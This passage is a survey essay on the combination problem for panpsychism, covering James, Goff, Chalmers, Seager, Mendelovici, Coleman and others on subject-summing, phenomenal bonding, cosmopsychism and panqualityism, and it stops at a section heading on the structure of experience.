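# The Combination Problem for Panpsychism

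## What panpsychism claims and why minds seem not to add up

Panpsychism is the view that the basic constituents of the physical world have conscious experience. If it is true, there is something it is like to be an electron or a quark, just as there is something it is like to smell coffee. A quark's experience would presumably be very simple, and today's panpsychists do not think particles have beliefs, plans or fears. A panpsychist can also deny that everything has a mind, holding for example that the particles in a rock have experience but the rock does not.

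Leibniz held a version of panpsychism in the early eighteenth century, and many philosophers and psychologists held one in the nineteenth. After a long spell out of fashion, it came back in the 2000s, mostly because philosophers were dissatisfied with the two main alternatives.

Physicalists hold that consciousness is just some arrangement of physical things that have no experience themselves. The best-known objection concerns zombies, imaginary creatures that match us particle for particle but have no experience. We seem able to conceive of them without contradiction. If whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, then zombies are possible, the physical facts do not guarantee experience, and physicalism is false. Dualists accept that conclusion and treat experience as a further basic ingredient of the world, but they have trouble explaining how experience affects physical events.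 If every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, it is hard to see what pain contributes when a hand jerks back from a hot stove.

*Panpsychism’s combination problem is a problem for everyone* (Angela Mendelovici, 2019) describes panpsychists as sharing the physicalist's ambition to explain human experience by something more basic, and the dualist's doubt that anything wholly non-experiential could explain it. They therefore place experience at the most basic level and hope to build human experience out of it.

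Constitutive panpsychism is the view that the experiences and physical relations of fundamental entities make up human experience, and so necessitate it. On this view, once the small experiences exist and are properly related, your headache must exist too, just as a wall must exist once its bricks are in position. No extra law of nature is needed to produce the headache.

Many panpsychists also accept a thesis that goes back to Bertrand Russell, that physics describes matter only by its structure and effects and leaves open what it is in itself. Mass, for example, is described by what it does (it resists acceleration and attracts other masses). Russellian panpsychism is the view that experience is the intrinsic nature that physics leaves out. William Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, sets out the usual argument. Things must have some intrinsic nature,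 science gives us no candidate for it, and consciousness is the one intrinsic feature we know of. Seager admits that many people find this unconvincing. Perhaps matter has an intrinsic nature that is not mental and that we cannot know, or perhaps it has none and the world consists only of relations.

David Chalmers argues in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016) that combining the two theses deals with mental causation better than any other form of panpsychism. Small experiences have effects because they play the role of mass or charge, and human experience has effects because it consists of small experiences. Without the constitutive thesis, the human mind is cut off from the causal powers of its parts. This account of mental causation therefore depends on whether small experiences can add up to a human one.

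### James's hundred feelings

William James thought that minds could not add up to a larger mind. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he began with the case for the opposing view. Evolution rearranges the same old atoms, so the appearance of consciousness looks like a break in the process. Saying that the first consciousness was tiny does not remove the break; James compares this to the girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying it was a very small one. If evolution is to be continuous, some consciousness must have been there from the start, with an atom of it for each atom of matter. James called this "mind-dust".

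Herbert Spencer thought he had evidence that feelings combine. Taps repeated up to about sixteen times a second sound like separate noises, while faster taps sound like one continuous tone. Spencer concluded that the tone is a compound of many little feelings. James replied that the merging could just as well happen in the nerves, before anyone feels anything. A frog's muscle twitches at each shock when the shocks are slow, but settles into one steady contraction when they are fast. A rapid series of causes can have a single effect, so Spencer's taps don't show that the tone is made of smaller feelings.

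James added that if feelings combined with one another directly, cutting a nerve path in the brain should make no difference, since the feelings could still join across the cut. This objection is less troubling today because a constitutive panpsychist can say that combination depends partly on the physical relations among the parts, in which case severing them should matter.

The objection that lasted is about what it could mean for feelings to combine. James wrote that if a hundred feelings were packed together as closely as possible, each would remain the feeling it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", and ignorant of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, a new fact that nobody could deduce from the first hundred. He also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence and having him think of it as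 hard as he can. Whether the men stand in a row or crowd together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

James put the same point in terms of ideas. A mind that thinks of *a* and *b* together knows both. If one mind thinks of *a* and another thinks of *b*, neither mind knows both. James said that treating the two cases as the same is like saying that *a*² + *b*² = (*a* + *b*)².

### The subject-summing argument

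The difficulty got its settled name about a century later, when Seager called it the combination problem in 1995. Philip Goff gave it a much sharper form in *Why Panpsychism doesn’t Help Us Explain Consciousness* (2009). In the 2016 paper, Chalmers divided it into three questions, one for each feature of experience that needs explaining. Experiences belong to a subject, meaning something that has them, so the first question is how small subjects could yield a larger one. Experiences also have qualities, such as the look of red, so the second is how a few basic qualities could yield all of ours. Finally, experiences have a structure, such as the layout of the visual field, so the third is how anything with the physical structure of a brain could yield the quite different structure we experience. Chalmers warns that an answer to one question may not fit with an answer to another.

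The question about subjects is the one James raised. Call a fundamental physical entity that has experiences a microsubject, and a larger subject, such as a person, a macrosubject. The subject-summing argument, in Chalmers's version, goes:

1. If constitutive panpsychism is true, then there are microsubjects whose existence, with the experiences they have, makes it necessary that a distinct macrosubject exists.
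2. No collection of subjects, whatever they experience, ever makes it necessary that a further subject exists.
3. So constitutive panpsychism is false.

Strictly, both premises should let us add any physical facts about how the microsubjects are arranged. Nearly all the dispute is over the claim that subjects never necessitate a further subject. The argument for this claim starts from the premise that, for any group of subjects with all their experiences, we can conceive of a world in which they exist and no other subject does. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible, and if it is possible for every group, then no group necessitates a further subject.

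Goff illustrates this with a new kind of zombie, a physical duplicate of himself in which every particle feels a slight pain and there is no other experience. The duplicate would scream if stabbed, but there would be no person there who was hurt. A panpsychist will object that slight pain is too poor a material for a mind. But we can vary the experiences so that one particle in the brain feels cold, another feels tired, and another has the experience of smelling roast beef, until every element of Goff's actual experience is present somewhere. As with the twelve men, it still seems coherent that nobody feels cold and tired and smells roast beef all together.

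Goff contrasts subjects with objects in space. The existence and exact location of all an object's parts settle the existence and location of the whole, so we cannot coherently imagine the parts all in place and the whole missing. Subjects do not seem to work this way. Goff allows one exception, in which a single particle already has the person's entire experience. But something would then have to keep that particle's experience matched to the state of the whole body, which Goff finds too strange to take seriously.

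Panpsychists could reply that such zombies are conceivable but impossible, just as we can conceive of water that is not H2O, though there could be no such thing. But physicalists say the same about ordinary zombies. Panpsychists who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable rely on the step from conceivable to possible, so they need a reason to reject that step here. Goff argues that they have no principled reason, since both cases involve the same two sorts of concept, physical and experiential. If the step fails in both cases, physicalism survives the objection from ordinary zombies and is the simpler theory. Chalmers makes the same complaint more mildly and counts the zombie argument against panpsychism as a significant challenge.

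A better reply questions whether we are really conceiving of what we think we are. We know almost nothing about what it is like to be a quark. Perhaps someone who did know would see that a brain full of such experiences must add up to a person. Goff replies that however exotic the experiences are, they still belong to many separate subjects, and the difficulty doesn't depend on what the experiences are like. If instead some hidden, non-experiential side of them makes them add up to a person, then that side explains our minds, and we could drop the claim that particles feel anything.

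The intuition comes from a picture of what a subject is. Siddharth S, in *Are Composite Subjects Possible?* (2024), identifies two parts of this picture: a subject is a genuine unity, not one thing merely by convention, and no other subject can have its particular experiences. Siddharth concedes that neither idea has a rigorous defence, but thinks that anyone who rejects them carries the burden of proof, because human subjects are the only ones we know from the inside. Chalmers notes that anyone who wants subjects to combine must deny that they are metaphysically basic, and suggests that the whole argument may rest on a tacit assumption that they are. That seems right, but denying that subjects are basic only allows for an account of how some of them could constitute another, without providing one.

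### Do wholes exist at all?

James also had a broader argument, which people sometimes confuse with the one about feelings. He held that things never combine into something new. In his view, water is just the same atoms arranged as H-O-H, and its supposedly new properties are the effects of those atoms on other things, such as our sense organs. A sum exists only for a bystander who considers its units together, or as an effect on something outside them. A mind plainly exists for itself and not just for bystanders, so it cannot be a sum.

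Chalmers lays out James's reasoning as a valid argument but rejects the premise that aggregates have no existence of their own, as most philosophers would. On the ordinary view, a water molecule exists whether or not anyone looks at it or anything reacts with it, and James offers little reason to think otherwise. The premise also rules out tables and brains, which is much more than James needed to argue against mind-dust. James accepted this consequence, holding that only "the everlasting atoms" exist and that we supply the rest by naming.

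On a more modest version, there is always a definite fact about whether a conscious subject exists, but never quite a definite fact about whether an aggregate does. Chalmers thinks this version is more plausible but still too controversial to rely on heavily. The subject-summing argument does not depend on any of this, since Goff grants that bricks make walls and denies only that subjects make subjects.

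### Letting new minds emerge

James allowed that the hundred feelings might, "by a curious physical law", be the signal for the creation of the hundred-and-first. Emergent panpsychism holds that something like this happens, with human experience arising from micro-experience by an extra law of nature rather than being made up of it. The subject-summing argument doesn't refute this view, because an emergent panpsychist can agree that small subjects never necessitate a large one and add that our world happens to have a law that produces one.

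A serious drawback of this view is that each human mind becomes a fundamental addition to the world, along with the law that produces it. The problem of mental causation also returns. If the physical causes of your actions are already sufficient, then your experience either does nothing, interferes with the physics, or causes what something else has already caused. Chalmers, who is drawn to panpsychism largely because it might avoid these options, sees little point in a version that brings them back. Goff adds that if we are allowed extra laws, they could link ordinary matter directly to human experience, without any experiencing particles. That would be dualism, which is a simpler theory. Seager also raises this worry, as a problem for panpsychists to answer.

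Some emergent panpsychists have tried to give the new mind a causal role. Gregg Rosenberg (2004) posits basic "high-level individuals" that have some effect on the things they emerge from. This requires denying that physical causes are always sufficient, which a dualist can also do. As Chalmers reports her view, Hedda Hassel Mørch (2014) holds that emergence can be intelligible rather than a brute fact, and that a human experience is the intrinsic nature of a large physical system that is more fundamental than its own parts. The real causal power would then lie in the experience. Chalmers asks how a whole can be more fundamental than the parts that bring it about, and whether two intrinsically identical particles could differ in causal power just because one is inside a brain.

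Seager's own proposal is fusion, or "combinatorial infusion". When small subjects combine, the larger subject absorbs them, and they no longer exist as separate subjects. This is appealing because James's hundred feelings are a problem only if all hundred remain, each closed off from the others.

Chalmers's reply depends on whether the small subjects and the large one exist at the same time. If they do, nothing has absorbed anything, and we still need to know how the many constitute the one. If the small subjects exist first and the large one replaces them, they cause it, and causes do not constitute their effects. The large subject then has no small ones to consist of, so it must itself be fundamental. If a special law produces it, the view is emergent panpsychism. If the large subject is identical to some fundamental physical entity, the view is what Chalmers calls identity panpsychism,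 in which a human mind is one of the basic things and nothing has to combine.

The identity reading is less odd than it sounds, because physics may contain something like fusion. In one sense, when two particles become entangled, neither remains a basic entity and only the joint system is one. Chalmers takes this seriously, but he doubts that brains sustain stable entanglement on the scale required, and he adds that a brain's quantum state does not look much like the structure of anyone's experience. Fusion therefore avoids James's objection by giving up the claim that existing small experiences make up ours, but it requires either a law that counts against the view or a physical hypothesis that currently looks unlikely.

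### Is everyone in the same boat?

Mendelovici thinks critics have been too quick to treat combination as a problem only for panpsychists. Experiences seem to combine in every ordinary mind. When you hear traffic while looking at a page, you have the two experiences together, which is more than having both at the same time. When you see a red square, you experience the redness as filling the square. The thought that Lisa loves Sally differs from the thought that Sally loves Lisa, although both involve the same concepts. Nobody has a good explanation of how this works, whatever their theory of mind.

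A natural objection is that these cases involve one subject throughout, whereas the panpsychist has to explain a new one. Mendelovici replies with a thin notion of a subject as just a set of experiences had together, so that explaining how they come to be had together also explains the subject. A difference remains, because the microsubjects are supposed to keep having their experiences separately, and there is no sign that your hearing of the traffic also belongs to some smaller listener. Mendelovici suggests that either the microsubjects fuse, as Seager thinks, or your experiences really do occur separately as well as together. We have no evidence for the second option, but it is hard to say what introspective evidence against it would look like.

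Mendelovici acknowledges that new qualities are harder to account for. A panpsychist has to explain how an apparently simple quality, such as the look of red, could result from combining others. The proposed parallel is learning to taste wine, which gives a person new and apparently simple taste experiences that build on older ones. But a critic can accept that this happens and still deny that the new experiences are combinations of anything.

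Mendelovici draws from these parallels what she calls the ignorance hypothesis, that mental combination plainly occurs but we do not understand it, so we must be missing some key fact about it. If so, we cannot rule out that small experiences add up to ours. She argues that physicalists cannot appeal to ignorance in the same way, because we know enough about physical facts to see that they concern only structure and change, which can only yield more structure and change.

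This helps the panpsychist less than it first appears to, because it depends on mental combination being a plain fact, which James would have denied. He held that someone who thinks the whole sentence has a single new thought, not a compound of twelve smaller ones. If he was right, the panpsychist has no everyday example of combination to point to. Mendelovici replies that a panpsychist could also deny combination, for instance by treating the whole universe as the one basic subject, which is cosmopsychism. But a panpsychist who does this is no longer building minds out of smaller ones.

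Pleading ignorance may usefully block the conclusion that panpsychism is false, but the larger problem is that panpsychism was supposed to explain human experience better than its rivals do, and pleading ignorance does not provide that explanation. Mendelovici concedes in a footnote that the zombies described by Goff and Chalmers suggest that physical, functional and micro-experiential ingredients will not be enough by themselves. Some further ingredient would have to join the small subjects together. She mentions phenomenal bonding as a candidate, a proposed relation that makes subjects jointly constitute a further subject.

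## Joining small minds or dividing a large one: phenomenal bonding and cosmopsychism

Goff once used an argument about particles in pain against panpsychism, but he now defends the view and has proposed two ways around the combination problem. The first, phenomenal bonding, keeps the small subjects and adds a special relation that joins them. The second, cosmopsychism, starts with one conscious universe and tries to explain how it contains individual people's minds.

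### The missing relation

In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, Goff first corrects his earlier comparison between subjects and bricks. He had said that we cannot coherently imagine the bricks in place without the tower, but he now thinks we can. Someone who, like James, denies that the bricks make up any further object may be wrong but is not contradicting himself.

Goff now says the difference is how well we understand what we are imagining. We can have the ordinary idea of a Lego brick without knowing what its plastic consists of, so we could be imagining something impossible without noticing. But when we attend to a pain, we learn exactly what it is to feel that way. If nothing is hidden and we can still coherently imagine a group of subjects with no further subject, such a group is possible.

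Goff accepts this reasoning but thinks it proves less than he once supposed. It shows that subjects do not produce a further subject just by existing and having the experiences they have. Engine parts do not make an engine either, until someone connects them in the right way. Perhaps subjects produce a further subject only when they stand in a certain relation, which Goff calls phenomenal bonding.

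The spatial and causal relations that physics describes do not seem to be enough to combine small subjects into a larger one. We can imagine the suffering particles at any distance from one another, pushing and pulling in any pattern, without any further subject existing. Goff concedes that we have no real grasp of the relation that would combine them. If we had, he says, the combination problem would never have occurred to us.

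But he argues that we would lack this grasp even if the relation existed. We cannot perceive how subjects are related as subjects, because we cannot perceive them as subjects at all. A surgeon who opens your skull sees your brain but not your experiences. We cannot find the relation by introspection either, because each of us is aware of only one subject from the inside, and we would have to be aware of two to notice how they are joined. So our failure to conceive of bonding is poor evidence against it.

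We can still refer to bonding as whatever relation makes subjects produce a further subject, and it might be a relation we already know under another description. Russellian panpsychists say that physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of mass and charge, and Chalmers points out that they can say the same of relations. Physicists describe spatial relations mathematically, which leaves open what it is in itself for two things to be some distance apart. Goff suggests that the spatial relation might, in itself, be phenomenal bonding. Chalmers mentions causation as another candidate.

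Goff considers the combination problem insoluble for constitutive panpsychism, and he doesn't offer bonding as a defence of that view. He distinguishes intelligibly producing something from constituting it. If God wills that there be light, it follows that there is light, but the light is something new and does not consist of God's willing it. Goff thinks bonded subjects could produce a person in this way. The person would then be an addition to the world, as in emergent panpsychism, and the view would face the same problem with mental causation. Other philosophers have defended bonding as a constitutive view.

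### One giant subject or far too many

Even if bonding is possible, we need to know which subjects it joins. Chalmers thinks the natural candidate for the bonding relation is co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that someone has together, such as seeing a bird and hearing its song. He then raises a dilemma, which James's example of a hundred feelings illustrates.

Suppose bonding is transitive, so that if one feeling is bonded to a second and the second to a third, the first is bonded to the third. If each of the hundred feelings is bonded to its neighbour, all hundred belong to a single subject. James said this could not happen, so transitivity seems to help the panpsychist. But if bonding is the hidden nature of spatial or causal relations, the chain of bonds extends beyond your head to everyone else's, and the whole universe contains one giant subject.

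Suppose that bonding is not transitive and that each bonded pair makes its own subject. If all hundred feelings are bonded to one another, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and so 4,950 new subjects, each with only two of the feelings. Similarly, James's twelve men would produce sixty-six subjects who each think of two words, but none who thinks of the whole sentence.

We want a relation that joins the right parts of one brain and nothing else. Chalmers sees no fundamental physical relation that does this. The way a brain integrates information might, but that relation is built out of simpler ones. The panpsychist would then have to explain how simple relations that do not join minds add up to one that does, which is another combination problem.

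Goff is willing to accept even more subjects. If bonding is the spatial relation, he says, then every group of material objects makes up a subject, including the group of your nose, his teeth and the planet Venus. On this view, called universalism, a hundred particles would make up 2<sup>100</sup> − 101 further subjects, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>, one for every group of two or more.

Goff's main reason for going this far concerns vagueness. Common sense suggests that particles make up a conscious subject only when they make up something like a living organism. But no exact moment separates a sperm and an egg from a zygote, or a dying body from a corpse, so at some moments there would be no fact about whether a subject exists. Borderline cases of tallness are harmless because a man still has an exact height, and we just haven't settled exactly which heights count as "tall". Goff thinks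 that "conscious" could be vague in this way only if it meant some kind of functioning, or if introspection did not reveal what it means. Panpsychists usually reject both. The remaining simple answers are that subjects never combine or that they always do. If people are composite subjects, the first is false.

Goff admits that this depends on a disputed theory of vagueness. A panpsychist could instead accept a sharp boundary between two almost identical arrangements of particles, but the boundary would look arbitrary, and a constitutive panpsychist has no special law to put it there. *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, a post on a philosophy blog, suggests that the consciousness found everywhere is extremely simple and involves no reflection or attention, which would also make universalism less implausible than it sounds. A more awkward consequence is that your brain minus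 any one particle would also be a subject, presumably with an experience very like yours, so universalism has to accept all of these subjects as well as you.

### Does bonding assume what it should explain?

In *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, Siddharth (2021) objects that Goff has only named what he needed to show was possible. Two cubes with a volume of one unit each, placed face to face without overlapping, have a total volume of two units. Someone could announce a relation called "volume contraction" that makes the total 1.5, and add that we don't understand this relation only because it is a brute fact about the world, but nobody would accept that. Siddharth thinks composite subjects are just as incoherent, because a subject is an indivisible unity and no two subjects can have the very same experience.

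In 2017 Gregory Miller proposed that bonding is co-consciousness, and that we can extend this idea from one mind to several, much as we extend "earlier than" from days to the billions of years of cosmic history. Siddharth replies that co-consciousness as we know it relates experiences, whereas bonding has to relate subjects. The method also seems to allow too much. Two unit cubes that overlap occupy less than two units of volume, so by the same method we could "extend" volume contraction to cubes that only touch.

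Miller gives the best reply in *A Reply to S Siddharth’s ‘Against Phenomenal Bonding’* (2022). He says that the subject-summing argument is about an explanatory gap between small subjects and large ones, and that proposing a relation to fill the gap does not beg the question. Other arguments do try to show that composite subjects are incoherent, but defenders of bonding answer those separately. Siddharth's argument relies on the unity and privacy of subjects, which bonding theorists deny, and supports them only with intuition. Miller adds that if subjects had no parts, none of us could be an animal or a brain.

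Miller also thinks that co-consciousness can relate subjects by relating their experiences, just as two tins of paint are alike because their colours are alike. We may even know of this relation between subjects from introspection. Your brain would still be conscious if it lost a few cells, so perhaps the part of it without those cells is conscious now too. If so, when you notice that you are seeing and hearing things together, you could be noticing a relation between the experiences of different subjects.

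I think this answers the charge of incoherence well. Nobody has shown that a shared experience contradicts what we mean by a subject in the way that volume contraction contradicts what we mean by volume. But Miller's answer does less to explain how particles make a person. If two experiences are co-conscious only when someone has them together, then of course co-consciousness guarantees a subject who has both. We still need to know what makes the experiences of separate particles co-conscious, and if the answer is the particles' spatial relations, Chalmers's dilemma comes back.

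### Wholes that inherit experiences

Luke Roelofs proposes more directly that a whole has whatever experiences its parts have. If one particle has experience A and another has experience B, the pair has both. Some physical properties are shared in this way. For example, if your hand is touching the wall, you are touching the wall. In the thesis *Combining Minds*, Roelofs argues that experience can be private in a weaker sense, which allows such sharing while keeping what matters about privacy.

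Chalmers objects that we cannot know this principle a priori (by reasoning alone), because we can apparently conceive of the particles having their experiences while the whole has none. Roelofs could reply that inheritance is necessary even so, but panpsychists usually reject that reply when physicalists give it. Inheritance alone also doesn't explain why the whole has the experiences *together*. A group of men that inherited all twelve words might think of each word without thinking of the sentence.

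Wang and Lin (2025), in *Universalist Panpsychism, Universalist Physicalism and the New Combination Problem*, raise a different problem for both Goff and Roelofs. They ask why, if every composite thing is conscious, different composites have such different experiences. Knowing that water and iron both consist of protons, neutrons and electrons does not tell us what makes them different. Goff would appeal to bonding, which we do not understand. Roelofs answers that the tiny experiences are so thoroughly mixed that we cannot attend to one without attending to the others, which is why we never recognise them in our own experience. Wang and Lin reply that this does not explain how the mixing turns such alien ingredients into familiar experiences. They also ask why all experiential properties should pass from parts to wholes when many physical ones do not, given that a rectangular table, for example,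 does not have rectangular particles.

Wang and Lin grant that universalism removes the original combination problem, which they take to be the question of why some composites are conscious and others are not. I think they concede too much. The subject-summing argument is about how any group of subjects could make another, and saying that every group does so doesn't explain how. Their new problem is mostly the old question about qualities, extended from brains to rocks and tables, but it is still a fair question that universalists have to answer.

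### Starting from the universe

Bonding theorists struggle to avoid the conclusion that all minds combine into one. Cosmopsychists instead start with a single mind, that of the universe as a whole. Their view builds on Jonathan Schaffer's (2010) priority monism, according to which the universe is the one fundamental thing and its parts depend on it.

Goff's later paper *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* puts this in terms of physical fields. Fields extend through all of space, and a particle is a local disturbance in one of them. If the fields are properties of the universe, a Russellian can say that their intrinsic nature is the universe's experience. The universe need not be intelligent or want anything, and its experience could be very complicated and meaningless.

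Itay Shani (2015) compares cosmic consciousness to an ocean and individual minds to vortices in it. Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager (2016) model their version of cosmopsychism, on which our experiences depend on the universe's, on Schaffer's monism. They argue that this also helps with the mismatch between the structure of experience and that of the brain. Goff (2017), in *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, treats a human mind as an aspect of the universe's consciousness, much as hue is an aspect of an experience of red.

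Cosmopsychist views don't need to build a large subject out of small ones, but they do have to explain how small ones come to exist, which is called the decomposition problem. A vortex is only water moving in a certain way, so once the water moves that way, the vortex has to exist. It is much less clear that the universe's experience guarantees yours. Goff admits that we can easily conceive of a conscious universe in which no person or animal is conscious. In terms of James's example, the universe has all hundred feelings together from the start, and cosmopsychists have to explain what could make ten of them yours and hide the other ninety from you.

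Chalmers thinks this is as hard as the original problem, and that the questions about qualities and structure return as well. One drastic response is to say that each of us is identical to the universe. But then you and I would be the same subject and have the same experiences, which is not how things seem to either of us.

Miller (2018), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, argues that the two problems are equivalent because both require one subject to be a proper part of another, that is, a part smaller than the whole. Miller proposes solutions meant to work for both views. If the problem has no solution, starting with a conscious universe instead of small minds does not help. It may even make sharing experiences stranger. Miri Albahari (2019) worries that a universe with all our conscious states would have all our thoughts, and would therefore hold contradictory beliefs whenever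 we disagree.

### Goff's hybrid

In a later paper, Goff tries to avoid this problem by distinguishing strong from weak emergence. Something emerges strongly if producing it requires an extra law of nature, and weakly if it is nothing over and above what was already there. In his hybrid cosmopsychism, subjects emerge strongly, but their experiential properties emerge only weakly. When a human subject comes into existence, it takes over some experiences that previously belonged to the universe. It gains and loses others over time, and perhaps all its experiences return to the universe when the organism dies.

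Goff explains the transfer with the example of a witch who passes her headaches on to strangers. The stranger gets the witch's own headache, not just a similar one, and she no longer has it. Transfers can also be partial. Someone looking at a lake surrounded by trees, with birds overhead, might pass on the experience of the trees and birds and keep the experience of the lake.

Two kinds of law are needed, one to determine where new subjects appear and another to determine which aspects of the universe's experience they receive. The second kind has to remove a great deal of detail, which Goff calls "thinning". The universe's experience in the region of your brain has all the detail of the underlying physics, while yours seems to match only certain patterns of information there.

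Goff uses integrated information theory (IIT) as an illustration. The theory ties consciousness to how far a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. A new subject might appear wherever something has more integrated information than any of its parts or any larger thing that contains it. Goff has to make an exception for the universe, because the theory in its usual form does not allow one conscious thing to contain another.

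The strongly emergent half of the view is meant to remove the explanatory gap. Together with these laws, a conscious universe guarantees that you exist, even if it might not do so alone. The weakly emergent half is meant to protect mental causation. Your pain was already one of the properties driving the physical world before it became yours, and it has the same effects in the same place afterward. So brains with subjects should obey the same physical laws as everything else, as they seem to. The view also avoids Albahari's contradictory universe, because the universe never has your thoughts. They exist as thoughts only after the thinning, when they are yours.

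Goff argues that particles could not pass their experiences to a larger subject in the same way. That subject would have a huge number of separate, tiny experiences without the relations between them. For example, six experiences arranged in a circle in the brain are not an experience of a circle. The universe's experience already includes such relations, so thinning it can leave some structure in place.

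This is ingenious, but it brings back part of the old problem with emergence. Every person is again a fundamental addition to the world, and we need extra laws to produce them. Dualists can also close the gap between brains and experience by adding laws. Goff replies that dualists need two fundamentally different kinds of property, whereas panpsychists need only experiential ones. That may make his view more elegant than dualism, but it still needs the extra laws.

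The hybrid view still faces a smaller version of the causal problem. Your experiences have effects, but your existence as a separate subject has no effect on anything you do, including what you say about being one. Without the law that produces new subjects, the universe would have kept the pain, your hand would still have jerked back from the stove, and your mouth would still have said "I'm in pain". Goff points out that, on one view of properties, experiences cannot exist or cause anything unless some subject has them, but the universe would have met that requirement just as you do.

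## Qualities without subjects and the structure of experience

Phenomenal bonding and cosmopsychism both make subjects fundamental, whether many tiny ones or one enormous one. Sam Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, argues that panpsychists are wrong to do this. He wants to keep qualities such as redness at the basic level but drop the idea that particles experience them.

### Red and Blue

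According to the subject-summing argument, the existence of small subjects does not guarantee the existence of a large one. Coleman makes the stronger claim that small subjects could not possibly combine to form a large one. *The incoherence challenge for subject combination* separates these two objections because a panpsychist might answer one without answering the other.

Suppose one tiny subject, Red, sees only red and another, Blue, sees only blue. Coleman thinks that a point of view consists partly in what it leaves out, so Red's is a view of red and nothing else. A larger subject that saw both colours would not have that view, so Red's point of view could not be part of it. If Red and Blue change as they combine, so that both see purple as the larger subject does, then three subjects are each seeing purple, and it is hard to understand how the third one's single view could consist of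 the other two. If Red and Blue instead disappear, the result is Seager's fusion, which Coleman counts as emergence because the small subjects no longer exist to constitute the larger one.

Kevin Morris (2017), in *The Combination Problem: Subjects and Unity*, traces Coleman's case to a distinction between mere aggregates and genuine unities, and to the claim that subjects cannot form a unity. Cody Turner, in a thesis on the exchange, describes Morris as defending panpsychism and its potential to solve the combination problem.

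Coleman's claim about exclusion looks open to challenge. A creature that sees only red does not see the absence of blue. If "and nothing else" describes the creature's situation and not its experience, the same experience of red could perhaps occur in a larger mind, alongside blue. The creature and the larger mind would still be different subjects, but Coleman would not have shown that they can't share an experience.

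Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, adds an objection that does not depend on points of view. One reason we attribute mass to particles is that their masses explain the mass of a table. If particles are subjects, that should likewise help explain why we are subjects. Hydrogen and oxygen bond because hydrogen's electrons are easy to share and oxygen's outer shell has room for them, but nothing about being a subject suggests how two subjects could bond. And if some unknown relation can turn many subjects into one, perhaps it could also turn qualities that nobody experiences into a subject. The particles' own experiences would then not help explain ours. Panpsychists can reply that we don't know what the particles' experiences are like, but they would then be admitting that they have not explained anything yet.

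### Redness that nobody sees

Panqualityism is the view that the basic ingredients of the world are qualities such as redness, which exist without anyone experiencing them. Ernst Mach, Bertrand Russell and the later William James seem to have held something like it. Panqualityism is a form of panprotopsychism, the view that the basic ingredients can together make up experiences but are not experiences themselves.

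If James's hundred feelings are a hundred qualities that nobody feels, there are no small subjects to combine. But panqualityists still have to explain how awareness arises from ingredients that have none. Coleman borrows David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, which says that a mental state is conscious when you have a suitable thought about being in it. On Coleman's version, your brain is full of qualities, and you experience the ones that your higher-order thought represents.

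If a separate thought covered each quality, nothing would bring the qualities together, just as nothing brings together the thoughts of James's twelve men. So Coleman proposes one very big thought that covers everything you experience at a given moment. It doesn't cover the qualities in anyone else's brain, because your brain has no suitable connections to them. James held that a sum exists for a bystander, and Coleman suggests that this thought is the bystander.

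Chalmers objects that we can conceive of creatures that have all these qualities and this organisation but are aware of nothing. Coleman calls them awareness zombies. Unlike ordinary zombies, they have real redness in their brains, but no one is aware of it. If such creatures are possible, qualities and organisation are not enough to make up experience.

Coleman replies that a zombie argument needs some felt quality to take away. Chalmers thinks awareness has one, because we are aware of our awareness of red as well as of the red. But when Coleman attends to his awareness of red, he finds only the red. He thinks we infer that we are aware, much as a television viewer can infer a camera without seeing it. He also argues that if awareness had a feeling of its own with no trace of red in it, nothing would identify it as awareness of red. If the feeling did include red, we would experience every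 quality twice, which we don't.

This is a good argument against a separate feeling of awareness, but the objection may not depend on such a feeling. Even according to panqualityism, the same redness can be experienced in one place and unexperienced in another. The difference cannot be a further quality, yet we are supposed to understand it. We can therefore ask whether anyone experiences the redness in a suitably organised brain. Coleman would say that the organisation settles this, but Chalmers denies that it does.

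Because panqualityists posit no subjects at the fundamental level, they do not have to explain how subjects combine, but they must explain how awareness arises. Like panpsychists, they also have to explain the variety and structure of experience.

### A small palette or a large one

Physicists describe particles using a short list of fundamental properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If each property has a single quality as its intrinsic nature, as Russellian views suggest, there are only a handful of basic qualities. But we experience a huge range of colours, sounds, smells, tastes and pains. Chalmers calls this the palette problem.

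On the small-palette answer, a few basic qualities are enough if they are the right ones. Five qualities that each came in ten strengths would allow 100,000 mixtures, so the number of combinations is not a serious obstacle. It is harder to explain how the qualities could mix. A surface that is somewhat red and somewhat white is pink, but a red particle and a white particle in different places do not seem to make anything pink. Coleman suggests that quantum entanglement could help by letting us treat the two particles as one item, which would then have both qualities. The red and white would still contribute to the pink, but we could no longer find either separately.

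Even if qualities can mix, some of ours, such as the smell of roses and the blue of the sky, seem too different to be arrangements of the same ingredients. Coleman follows Charles Hartshorne in proposing that all qualities lie on one continuum, as colours do, and that we do not experience every step along it. It can be hard to say whether we hear or feel a deep drumbeat, and whatever a shark experiences through its electric sense might lie somewhere between colours and tastes. The basic qualities would probably be ones we cannot directly imagine, and Coleman hopes that a genius will one day work out what they are. A continuum would show that tastes and colours are not absolutely different, but we would still need a reason to think that both are mixtures of the same few basic qualities.

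A large-palette answer puts all the colours, smells and other qualities at the basic level, so there may be no need to mix them. But there are only a few physical roles for qualities to play, so most of them seem to be left without one. Perhaps many qualities can play the same role, so that one electron's charge is a shade of blue and another's is the taste of mint. Chalmers points out that there would then be a vast number of fundamental properties and laws beneath the apparent simplicity of physics.

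Pat Lewtas (2016) argues in *Building minds* that panpsychists should give up the Russellian view because it allows too few basic experiences, and those of the wrong kind. Their natures have to suit physical roles rather than the needs of a mind, and they can't change when they combine because they must go on supporting the same physical properties. Lewtas treats experience as an extra, non-physical property of some particles, which can be transformed as a cook transforms ingredients into a meal. This puts fewer constraints on experience, but it loses the Russellian explanation of how experience affects the physical world. Lewtas suggests that physical things might change themselves in response to experiences that are otherwise passive. If so, physics would be incomplete without experience, and Russellians hoped to avoid that sort of revision.

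### Why experience is not shaped like a brain

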